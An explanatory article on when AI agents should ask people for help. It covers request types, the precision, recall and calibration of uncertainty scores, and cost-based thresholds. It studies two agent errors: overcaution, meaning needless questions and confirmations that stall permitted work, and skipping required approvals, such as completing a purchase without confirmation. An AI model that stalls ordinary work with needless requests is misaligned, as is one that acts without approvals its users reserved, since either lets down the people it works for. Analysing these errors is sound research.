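# When an AI agent should ask for help: the trade-off between needless requests and missed failures

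## The decision to ask and its two errors

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task for a person through a series of actions, such as editing code, filling in web forms or moving a robot arm. Many agents can also stop partway and ask a person for information, a decision, permission or help with the work. Any such stop is a request, and whoever receives it is the helper. In many tests, the helper is a program that plays the person. An agent can make two errors: asking when it would have managed alone, or carrying on when it should have asked.

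*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that later work has borrowed. A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic, and the person means the plastic one. If the robot chooses the metal bowl without asking, it may wreck the microwave or start a fire. This is a missed failure, because the robot needed help and did not ask for it. If the plastic bowl were the only one there and the robot still asked which bowl to use, that would be an unnecessary request, because the person would have to stop and answer a question with only one possible answer.

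Ren and colleagues set aims for their robot that address both errors. It should ask often enough to complete a share of tasks that the user fixes in advance, but otherwise ask for as little help as possible. These aims conflict. An agent commonly asks when its estimated uncertainty reaches some threshold, and lowering that threshold tends to prevent missed failures but also lead to more unnecessary requests.

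### Three kinds of request

In the microwave case, the robot doesn't know something about what the person wants, so its request is a clarification. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, distinguishes this kind of missing information from difficulty in the task itself. A shopping agent told to "find me a shirt" may have low confidence because the person named no colour or size, or because the shop stocks many similar shirts. Asking the person supplies the missing colour and size, but helps much less when the agent struggles to tell similar products apart.

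Sometimes the instruction is clear but the agent cannot do the job. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) studies a robot that opens latched doors to meeting rooms. The robot may miss the handle or hit the door frame with its elbow. When a learned estimate of its chance of success stays low for long enough, it stops and calls a remote operator, who can then look after several robots at once instead of standing beside one.

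The remaining kind is a request for approval. The agent may know exactly what the person wants and be able to do it, but the person should review the action before the agent takes it. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that browses the web, OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email.

All three kinds occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorts the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of the stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In 12% it needed credentials or access, which is help with something the agent cannot do, and in 11% it needed approval. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic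 information or test results, which could fall under more than one heading. The percentages are rough because a language model did the sorting, and they cover only the reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The kind of request matters a good deal to whoever has to answer it, but less for scoring. In every case, an evaluator has to decide whether the agent asked and whether the situation called for asking. A clarification was called for if a necessary detail was missing, a request for help with the task if the agent would have failed alone, and a request for approval if the person or the developer had reserved the action for human consent.

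### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Two yes-or-no questions give four outcomes. The table below fills them in with invented counts for an agent that worked through 100 tasks.

| | Agent needed help | Agent did not need help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent asked** | 15 (needed requests) | 10 (unnecessary requests) | 25 |
| **Agent did not ask** | 5 (missed failures) | 70 (handled alone) | 75 |
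| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- Precision is the share of the agent's requests that were needed: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of the situations needing help in which the agent asked: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the situations not needing help in which the agent asked anyway: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
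- The help rate is the share of all situations in which the agent asked, needed or not: 25 of 100, or 25%.
- The base rate is the share of all situations in which the agent needed help: 20 of 100, or 20%. It describes the tasks and the agent's competence at them, and has nothing to do with how often the agent asks.

They hang together in a simple way:

help rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

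With the numbers above, the overall request rate is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.25. The first product is the rate of needed requests and the second is the rate of unnecessary ones, so precision is the first product divided by the sum.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easily confused because both concern unnecessary requests. Gokmen and colleagues report 86% precision and 81% recall for their door-opening robot, on more than 2,000 real runs. They also write that it wrongly asks for help on as little as 14% of successful runs, which would be a false-alarm rate. But 14% is 100% minus the precision, so it is the share of *requests* that were unnecessary. The precision, the recall and the 89% accuracy in their results imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%, half the stated figure.

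The word "positive" can also be confusing. From here on, a positive case is one in which the agent needed help, so a false positive is an unnecessary request and a false negative is a missed failure. Some papers reverse this, and Matsnev uses both conventions. When he scores clarification, a positive is a task with missing details. When he scores how well an agent's confidence predicts the outcome of a run, the label 1 means success, so a false positive there indicates overconfidence rather than overcaution.

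Studies also differ in what they count. Matsnev counts whole tasks, treating an agent as having asked if it asks at any step. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hide three to five gaps or contradictions, which they call blockers, in each programming or database task. They compute precision over the agent's questions and recall over the blockers, so one task can contain several needed requests, several unnecessary ones and a missed failure.

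### Two meanings of "needed"

The left-hand and right-hand columns of the table depend on which definition of needing help we choose. An agent can count as having needed help if it would have failed alone, or if somebody labelled the task as ambiguous or incomplete, regardless of how the agent handled it.

Counting errors by outcome and counting them by label give different results when the robot makes a lucky guess. Suppose the metal bowl is back on the counter, and the robot picks a bowl at random and happens to take the plastic one. The food gets warm, so by outcome the robot did not need help and was right not to ask, but by label its silence was an error because the instruction was ambiguous. Over 100 such kitchens, a robot that never asks and chooses at random will have about 50 missed failures by outcome and 100 by label. Trinh and colleagues complain that most benchmarks for programming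 agents score only the finished work, so a lucky guess scores as well as asking would have.

An agent can also need help when its instruction is clear. The door robot fails at some doors even though its instruction is clear, and a labeller who looked only for ambiguity would find no case in which it needed help.

Each meaning has its own weakness. Outcomes are hard to judge because once the helper steps in, nobody sees how the agent would have done alone. Gokmen and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their robots run to the end, having people mark each run as a success or a failure, and only then working out where the robot would have stopped to ask. This is possible with recorded runs of a door-opening robot but much harder with an agent working in somebody's email.

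Labels avoid this problem but bring in the labeller's opinion. Ren and colleagues present the metal and plastic bowls as a clear case for asking. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) treat the same choice as one that becomes clear once the robot considers safety, since only the plastic bowl belongs in a microwave. Their example of an instruction that stays ambiguous has three bowls, made of stainless steel, plastic and ceramic. A robot that asks which of the original two bowls to use is therefore right by the first account, but by the second it has bothered a person with a question it could have answered itself. In *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, whether the robot should ask depends on the type of ambiguity. It should ask only when the doubt concerns the user's preferences, and carry on without asking in the other ambiguous tasks.

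For approvals, the label for whether the agent should have asked usually comes from a rule, and the outcome hardly matters. If an agent is required to confirm purchases and buys a train ticket without asking, it has missed a required request, even if it bought the right ticket and did no visible damage.

Some studies define one error by label and the other by outcome. Liang and colleagues define an over-ask rate, the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain, which is a false-alarm rate by label. Their over-step rate measures the opposite error by outcome, as a share of the cases in which the robot was certain. In the invented table above, the equivalent rate would be 5 of 75, about 7%, even though the agent missed 5 of the 20 cases that mattered, or 25%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who took the 7% for the share of needed requests that the agent failed to make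 would badly overrate the agent.

Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks to make the two meanings coincide. They kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask for help, and they rejected any blocker whose answer an agent could find by searching or guessing. An agent that doesn't ask will therefore nearly always fail these tasks, so the label and the outcome agree. This makes the tasks somewhat artificial, since ordinary work has many gaps that a sensible guess can fill.

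### Why neither error can be judged alone

An agent that always asks has perfect recall. On the 100 tasks in the table, it would make all 20 needed requests, along with 80 unnecessary ones. An agent that never asks would make no unnecessary requests but would miss all 20 cases where it needed help. Each agent avoids one error completely without judging whether a task requires help. Never asking can still look respectable if we count only correct decisions, because it is right on 80 of the 100 tasks, while the agent in the table is right on 85.

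The help rate is no better as a single measure. An agent that asks on 25 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, has the same help rate as the agent in the table, but on average only 5 of its requests will be needed, compared with 15 for the agent in the table. Liang and colleagues warn that a low help rate can mislead, since a good robot ought to ask whenever the instruction is ambiguous. Two of the planning methods they tested asked for help on 63% of tasks, but when the robot went ahead without asking, it was wrong 36% of the time under one method and 22% under the other.

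*CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to clarify instructions, reports something similar for recall. Its proposed method asks about roughly 86% of vague instructions and decides correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Rival methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in overall accuracy, because some of them also ask about complete instructions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task in which the agent should ask with a closely matched one in which it should act. An agent that asks in both has not shown that it can tell when asking is needed.

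An agent can also ask at the right moment about the wrong thing, an error the table does not show. Liang and colleagues imagine a robot that has to bring a soda and asks whether the person wants Coke, Sprite or an apple. It was right to ask, but the apple shows that it misunderstood the request. Trinh and colleagues count any question unrelated to a blocker as unnecessary. In their example, an agent asks its helper fifty questions in a task with five blockers and resolves four of them, so its recall is 80% and its precision 8%. They combine the two with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure, and the agent scores 14.5%.

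Published figures on approval often measure missed requests but not needless ones. OpenAI reports a "confirmation recall" of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, meaning that the agent correctly checked with the user before 91.0% of relevant actions, and adds that flaws in the test make this an underestimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.93 on confirmations in general, but no figure for needless confirmations. If those scores are also recalls, an agent that asked permission before every click would score perfectly.

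OpenAI also recognises the other error, asking when it isn't necessary. Its evaluations of an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, include a category called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it surprisingly classes as deceptive behaviour. OpenAI tells developers that the newer GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and keep going.

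## How an uncertainty score and a threshold decide when to ask

Before each action, the agent or a program monitoring it scores how uncertain the action is and compares the score with the threshold. *ReDAct* (2026), a method for agents built on language models, is a simple example. A small model proposes an action, and a formula calculates a score from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its proposal. If the score is above the threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. An agent could use the same comparison to decide when to ask a person.

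The outcome then depends on the choice of score and where the threshold is set. A poor score limits what any threshold can achieve.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the kitchen robot's model gives "metal" 55% and "plastic" 45%, the near-tie is a sign of doubt. Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway, but many companies that sell access to their models do not release these probabilities. Token probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, gives the example of a model that may look unsure because it splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", two versions of the same answer.

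Another approach is to run the model several times on the same situation and measure how much its answers disagree. This needs only the model's output text, but taking ten samples at every step requires about ten times as much computation as taking one. Agreement is also harder to judge between actions than between answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that the same command can have different results once the environment has changed.

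The method that takes the least computation is to have the model write down its confidence as a number. This works with any model and needs no extra runs, but the numbers tend to be high and round. Lin and colleagues tested several models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

Developers with access to a model's internal activity, or with a large stock of past runs, can train a separate predictor of failure. Gokmen and colleagues trained one for a door-opening robot, using about 9,000 runs collected from more than 100 earlier versions of its control program. People marked each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1), and every moment in the run received a discounted version of that mark, closer to zero the further it was from the end. A neural network learned to predict this value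 from the robot's depth sensor readings. In a typical good run, the predicted value starts near zero and climbs. In one bad run, it fell below −0.3 as the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame.

The robot asks for help when the value stays at or below −0.15 for 20 consecutive frames, or two seconds. The wait keeps the robot from calling the operator over a brief dip, but it also delays the request, which matters if the elbow is already moving. Cutting the wait to half a second lowers F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81.

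### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good in two ways. It has good calibration if the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the actions given 80% confidence succeed. It has good discrimination if it ranks the actions that will fail above the ones that will succeed.

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

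ECE = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions at 90% confidence, of which 70 succeed, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 50 succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average weighted by the number of decisions, is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of zero.

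The common measure of discrimination is ROC-AUC, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed action has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

An agent can be well calibrated and still have a poor ROC-AUC. If it succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always reports 90% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its ROC-AUC is 0.5. Its score is useless for deciding when to ask, because any threshold makes it ask about every task or none.

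Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a less extreme case in a puzzle game where a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it from 24 and place it. They compared three confidence scores for the same 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. The raw token probabilities averaged 97% confidence and had an ECE of 0.44. Rescaling them reduced the ECE to 0.16, and asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave an ECE of 0.15. This large improvement in calibration barely changed how well the scores separated right placements from wrong ones. The ROC-AUCs were 0.64, 0.62 and 0.65 respectively, and the differences could be due to chance.

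Which cases a threshold can select depends only on how the score ranks them. If you rescale the score without changing the order of the cases, each old threshold has a new one that sends exactly the same cases to the helper. Calibration becomes important when the threshold is meant to be a probability of failure, as in "ask if the chance of failure is above 10%", which is how one would set it by weighing the burden of asking against the harm of failing.

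### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

A hypothetical agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 would fail without help. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to the same invented score.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Safe cases flagged | Missed failures | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 270 | 10 | 25% | 90% | 30% |
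| Middle | 70 | 90 | 30 | 44% | 70% | 10% |
| High | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% | 40% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more failures and adds 70 unnecessary requests, a little over two for each extra failure caught. Lowering it again catches 20 more failures but adds 180 unnecessary requests, or nine for each. This is normal with a reasonable score, because the clearest failures are caught first and the rest look much like safe cases. Whether avoiding one failure justifies nine unnecessary requests depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unnecessary request, which the table doesn't show.

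The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. Using straight lines to join the three points here and the two corners, where the agent never asks and always asks, gives an area of about 0.87. Changing the threshold moves the agent to another point on this curve, but no point on it corresponds to catching 90 failures with 90 false alarms. To achieve that, the agent needs a better score that ranks the cases differently.

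Gokmen and colleagues give an example of each kind of change. Their simplest predictor, which gave every frame in a run the same label, reached 73% precision and 74% recall, while their value-based predictor reached 86% and 81%. When they loosened the rule for the value-based predictor until it caught 97% of failures, they got "57% false positives". It is unclear whether that is a share of the requests or of the successful runs, but given the failure rate that their other results imply, more than half of the requests would be unnecessary either way.

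Changing how an agent is trained can have much the same effect as changing the threshold. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) trained a simulated robot to decide at each step whether to carry on through a building or hand over the controls to a human expert, played by a route-planning program. The training rewarded reaching the goal and penalised asking. With no penalty, the expert took 71% of the actions and the robot reached its goal in 96% of attempts. With a moderate penalty, the expert took 30% of the actions and the success rate was 91%. With the full penalty, the expert took 13% and the success rate was 62%, compared with 52% for the robot on its own. The first large cut in help lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and the next lowered it by 29, a pattern similar to the one in the invented table when read from low to high. But each penalty produced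 a newly trained policy, so these are not three thresholds on one score.

Another weakness of using precision to choose the threshold is that it changes with the base rate of failure, even if the score stays equally good. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 decisions would fail, and the middle threshold still catches 70% of failures and flags 10% of safe cases. The agent then makes 7 needed requests and 99 unnecessary ones, and precision drops from 44% to 7%. A threshold that seemed sensible in a test full of difficult tasks may therefore produce too many unnecessary requests in ordinary work.

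### A threshold written into a prompt

Matsnev tested whether an agent would ask at better moments if its output reflected his distinction between missing information and a difficult task. At every step, his agent writes two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, request uncertainty, is the only one that can trigger a question. It is 0 if the instruction leaves nothing open, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they did not mention, and 1 if critical details are missing. The second, action confidence, is the agent's estimate of how likely its next move is to bring the task closer to completion.

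He ran five language models in WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Each environment had 100 tasks, and he made half of them incomplete by deleting details such as a product's colour or where a mug should go. If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction and continued.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the two-number method achieved an average F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with 0.39 for agents that wrote a single confidence number. In the store, the averages were 0.46 and 0.18. Some individual results were poor, such as GPT-5.1's precision of 27% and recall of about 10% in the store. Roughly half the tasks had incomplete instructions, so an agent asking at random would have had a precision of about 50%. GPT-5.1 therefore asked more often when the instruction was complete than when it was incomplete.

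Matsnev then repeated the experiment with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These are four of the ten combinations of model and environment:

| Model and environment | Precision at 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | Recall at 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, household | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.48 / 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, household | 0.55 / 0.59 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, store | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.70 / 0.14 |
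| GLM-4.7, store | 0.52 / 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.83 / 0.49 |

As in the invented table, GPT-5.1's precision on the household tasks rises and its recall falls as the threshold increases. The precision close to 1 at a threshold of 0.75 may mean little, because the recall and accuracy that Matsnev reports there are consistent with a run in which the agent asked only once, correctly.

DeepSeek's results on the household tasks differ because precision rises with no lasting loss of recall. A fixed score could still produce this pattern. If the model gave most incomplete tasks a 1 and many complete tasks a 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.75 would remove only unnecessary requests. The published rates imply that its false-alarm rate fell from about 73% to 24%, which fits that explanation well.

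The results from the store are harder to explain in this way. When the threshold increased from 0.25 to 0.5, recall rose from 0.58 to 0.70 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7. If each case's score were fixed, recall could not rise, because a higher threshold can only remove requests. Chance may explain part of the increase, because each threshold required a fresh run with at most about 50 incomplete tasks.

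But changing the threshold may also change the score itself. Matsnev wrote the threshold into the prompt, instructing the agent to ask if its request uncertainty reaches that number, so the model reads the threshold before it writes its score. The same request for a shirt might get a 0.6 under one prompt and a 0.7 under another, and end up above the threshold in one case and below it in the other. The agent also sees its earlier scores at later steps, so a small difference near the start can change the rest of the run. Runs at the three thresholds may therefore differ in how the agent scores and acts, as well as in the cutoff.

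A cleaner experiment would keep the threshold out of the prompt, record the scores and apply the thresholds afterwards. Gokmen and colleagues did this with their door robot, comparing many limits and waiting times on the same recorded runs. This works less well for an agent that continues after getting an answer, because the answer changes the rest of the run, but one could still compare where each threshold would have produced the first request.

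Tuning the threshold improved Matsnev's results only slightly. Averaged over the five models, F1 on the household tasks was 0.71 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.75, and the thresholds ranked in the same order on the store tasks. F1 varied much more between models than between the two lower thresholds.

GPT-5.1's action confidence was too high with every prompt and on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. Matsnev suggests that an agent that has settled on an action tends to justify it. He concludes that the confidence scores may help to rank runs but cannot be used as probabilities.

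Even the ranking needs care. One way to score a whole run is to multiply the confidences from all its steps. For GPT-5.1 on the ordinary household tasks, this gave a ROC-AUC between 0.90 and 0.96, which sounds excellent. Matsnev then replaced every confidence with a random number and got between 0.92 and 0.94. A score of one divided by the number of steps did better still, at 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score was mostly counting steps. (His formula takes the geometric mean, which should cancel most of this effect, but the calibration errors he reports for the random numbers fit a plain product.)

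An agent in the middle of a run doesn't yet know the run's final length, so Lin and colleagues recommend comparing any uncertainty score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. If the score cannot beat that baseline, the agent might as well ask for help after a fixed number of steps.

Writing down uncertainty may also make the agent worse at the task. Average task success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% when the agent wrote a single confidence number, 27.8% when it could also see its earlier numbers, and 27.0% with the two-number method. Matsnev attributes the decline to the reasoning the agent uses to judge whether the request is complete. But each average comes from about 2,500 runs, so chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Some individual drops are larger. GPT-5.1's success on REAL, a set of simulated websites, fell from 32% to 19%, though its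 success on the ordinary household tasks rose by about one percentage point.

### When the score misses the source of the error

The puzzle study helps to explain why a score can reflect real doubt and still be a poor trigger for requests. Poelitz and colleagues replayed recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model separately for the probability that the person meant each of the 24 pieces. They summarised the answer by its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

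H = −Σ p × ln p

If the model is certain of one piece, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely pieces give about 0.69, and 24 equally likely pieces give about 3.18.

They then examined a simple rule that flags a placement if its entropy is at or above the model's median. Across the three models, with the board shown either as an image or as text, the rule caught 57–68% of wrong placements but also flagged 41–48% of correct ones. The rule was for expressing doubt about a placement already made, but a rule for asking beforehand would also have to distinguish wrong placements from correct ones. On the 1,000 decisions above, even the best of these pairs, 68% and 41%, would mean 68 needed requests and 369 unnecessary ones. The middle threshold in the table caught 70 failures with 90 false alarms.

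Entropy reflected vague instructions better than it reflected confusion between similar-looking pieces. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, from a full description to "Place the next piece", average entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 and the error rate from 0% to 77%. When they kept the instruction the same and added similar-looking pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% but entropy barely changed. The model often moved most of its probability to one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the look-alikes, and its confidence in that piece was nearly as high as it had been in the right one. A threshold low enough to catch such errors would also flag many good placements.

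The models asked less often when they decided for themselves whether to ask. With the board shown as an image, they asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions. GPT-5, which asked most, did so on 22% of the turns where the original AI player had chosen wrongly and 11% of those where it had chosen correctly. With the board as text, GPT-5 asked more often, but at nearly the same rate after wrong choices (29%) as after correct ones (27%).

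A weak score also makes it harder for people to judge the agent's choices. In an experiment with 210 participants, people who saw a precise description of the chosen piece accepted 57% of wrong placements and 79% of correct ones. When the researchers added expressions of doubt only to placements they knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. When the researchers used entropy to decide where to add doubt, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and only 60% of correct ones. This is consistent with how poorly entropy identified errors, since 69% of the placements it flagged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements in the experiment.

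### How errors build up over many steps

So far each decision has stood alone. An agent that checks its score at every step gets a new chance of a false alarm each time. If the false-alarm rate is *f* per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary request in *T* safe steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one unnecessary request in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the middle threshold in the table, where the rate is 10%, the chance reaches 65% after only ten steps. To keep it down to 5% over 100 steps, the agent would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. Long tasks offer more chances for a false alarm, which is one reason why results for steps can look so different from results for whole tasks, such as Matsnev's.

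Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that is wrongly unsure which folder the user means may be unsure about it at every step, so false alarms can cluster in some runs and be absent from others. With a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run could be anywhere from 1%, if false alarms always occur at all 100 steps together, to 100%, if no run has more than one. The door robot's 20-frame rule has the same problem, because neighbouring frames look alike and twenty low values in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty independent warnings.

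Extra steps can also help when a problem develops slowly. An agent with a 40% chance of noticing the problem at each step has a 78% chance of noticing it within three steps, if the steps are independent. But if the agent sends an email to the wrong person at the first step, noticing later is too late to prevent the mistake.

Failures also accumulate over many steps. If a single error ruins the task, an agent with a 99% chance of success at each of 100 independent steps will complete the task only 37% of the time. When steps are not independent, multiplying their confidences can give the wrong answer even if each one is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%, but the real chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product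 is still 25%, but the real chance is zero. On household tasks, they found that successes tended to occur together, so the product of the step success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole run. Overconfidence at individual steps raises the estimate, but the two errors may not cancel.

An agent can also lose track of its uncertainty between steps. *LProp* (2026), a paper on carrying uncertainty through an agent's work, describes how one step may pass on its result without the uncertainty. For example, an agent might guess that "the report" means last month's report, then spend ten steps summarising it. Each of those steps can have a low uncertainty score, because summarising the chosen file is easy. The agent should have asked which report the user meant, but a threshold applied to the later steps won't prompt that question.

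The agent therefore has to decide when to ask as well as whether to. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 agent runs and tried four kinds of help from software at every point before the end: prompts to reflect, a critic, a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty scores separated failed runs from successful ones with a ROC-AUC of at most 0.73. The scores that did this best were not the best at finding the step where help would do the most good. Stepping in at a random point also made successful runs worse on average, so a false alarm did harm beyond the interruption itself.

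Li and colleagues got better results by training a monitor on the measured effect of help at each step and limiting how often it disturbed runs that were going well. Across 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, the monitor raised performance by an average of 7.8 percentage points over leaving the agent alone. It used the same 14 scores but learned to estimate how much the result would change with help, while a plain threshold uses only how uncertain the agent seems.

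## Choosing the threshold from the costs of asking and failing

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it, leaving it for someone else to read. It should reject when the expected cost of naming the character is higher than the cost of a rejection. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection 0.2, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. The exact probability does not have to be known, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how the error rate under this optimal rule depends on how often the machine rejects.

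An agent's version of the rule needs one more term, because help can fail too. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails if it acts alone, *L* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of a request, and *r* the probability that the task still fails after the helper steps in. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking costs *c* for certain, plus an expected loss of *rL*. Asking is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *c* + *rL*, or

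p > c/L + r

Suppose a request takes 5 minutes of the person's time, we measure the harm from a failure in minutes too, and the task still fails 2% of the time with help.

| Loss from a failure (L) | c/L | Threshold (c/L + r) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

If a failure wastes ten minutes, the agent should ask only when it is more likely than not to fail, but if a failure wastes two working days, it should ask once the chance of failure reaches 2.5%. The threshold never falls below *r*, the helper's failure rate, because an agent that fails 1% of the time gains nothing by handing its task to someone who fails 2% of the time. If a failure wastes less than about 5 minutes, the threshold is above 1, so the agent should never ask.

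*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule for a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one. In its example, the larger model is right 90% of the time, a handover costs 0.15 and a wrong answer costs 1. A small model that has finished its work should therefore hand over if its chance of being wrong is above 0.15 + 0.10, or 25%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) leaves out *r* because the person's decision is correct by definition in its tests.

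### Reversible and irreversible actions

An agent clearing out a folder can move a file to the recycle bin or erase it for good. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being wrong about a file, and that restoring the file takes 10 minutes while recreating it takes 1,000. The expected loss is then 1 minute if the agent moves the file to the bin and 100 minutes if it erases it. If asking takes more than 1 minute but less than 100, the agent should ask before erasing the file but not before moving it to the bin.

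The 10-minute loss applies only if someone notices the mistake before the bin empties itself. If there is a 5% chance that nobody does, the expected loss is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 59.5 minutes, and the threshold drops from 52% to about 10%. An action that is reversible in principle can therefore need a much lower threshold than the time needed to undo it would imply.

### The 1,000 decisions again

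The same costs determine which threshold is best in the invented table of 1,000 decisions. To keep the sums simple, suppose help always works, so *r* is zero. The total cost is then 5 per request plus *L* per missed failure.

| Policy | Requests | Missed failures | Cost at L = 10 | Cost at L = 20 | Cost at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| High threshold | 60 | 60 | **900** | 1,500 | 6,300 |
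| Middle threshold | 160 | 30 | 1,100 | **1,400** | 3,800 |
| Low threshold | 360 | 10 | 1,900 | 2,000 | **2,800** |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The high threshold gives the lowest total loss when each failure counts as a loss of 10, the middle one when it counts as 20, and the low one when it counts as 100. When a failure counts as 10, even the best threshold reduces the total loss by only a tenth compared with never asking.

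The best choice changes with the cost of a failure. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 200 requests, which cost 1,000 and prevent 20 failures, so it lowers the total cost if a failure costs more than 50. This matches Chow's rule, because 20 of those 200 cases would fail, which is 10%, and the cost of a request divided by the cost of a failure is 5/50, also 10%. By the same calculation, never asking has the lowest total cost if a failure costs less than 7.5, and asking about everything does if a failure costs more than 320.

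### What an answer is worth

So far *r* has stood for everything that can happen after a request. When the request is a question, its value depends on what the agent would do with each possible answer. Decision theorists define this value of information as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. A question is worth asking if this value exceeds the cost of asking, which is possible only if some answer would lead the agent to a better action.

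This can give a very different ranking from uncertainty. Suppose the kitchen robot has two identical plastic bowls and no idea which one the person means. Its entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two options, but the answer is worth nothing because either bowl will do. Now suppose an office agent has to send a contract to "Sam" and is 95% sure which of two Sams the user means. Its entropy is only 0.20, but if sending the contract to the wrong Sam costs 1,000, a reliable answer avoids an expected loss of 50, ten times the cost of the question.

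A request for approval can be worth making even if the agent learns nothing about what the user wants. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) count a change in the agent's permissions as one way an answer can have value.

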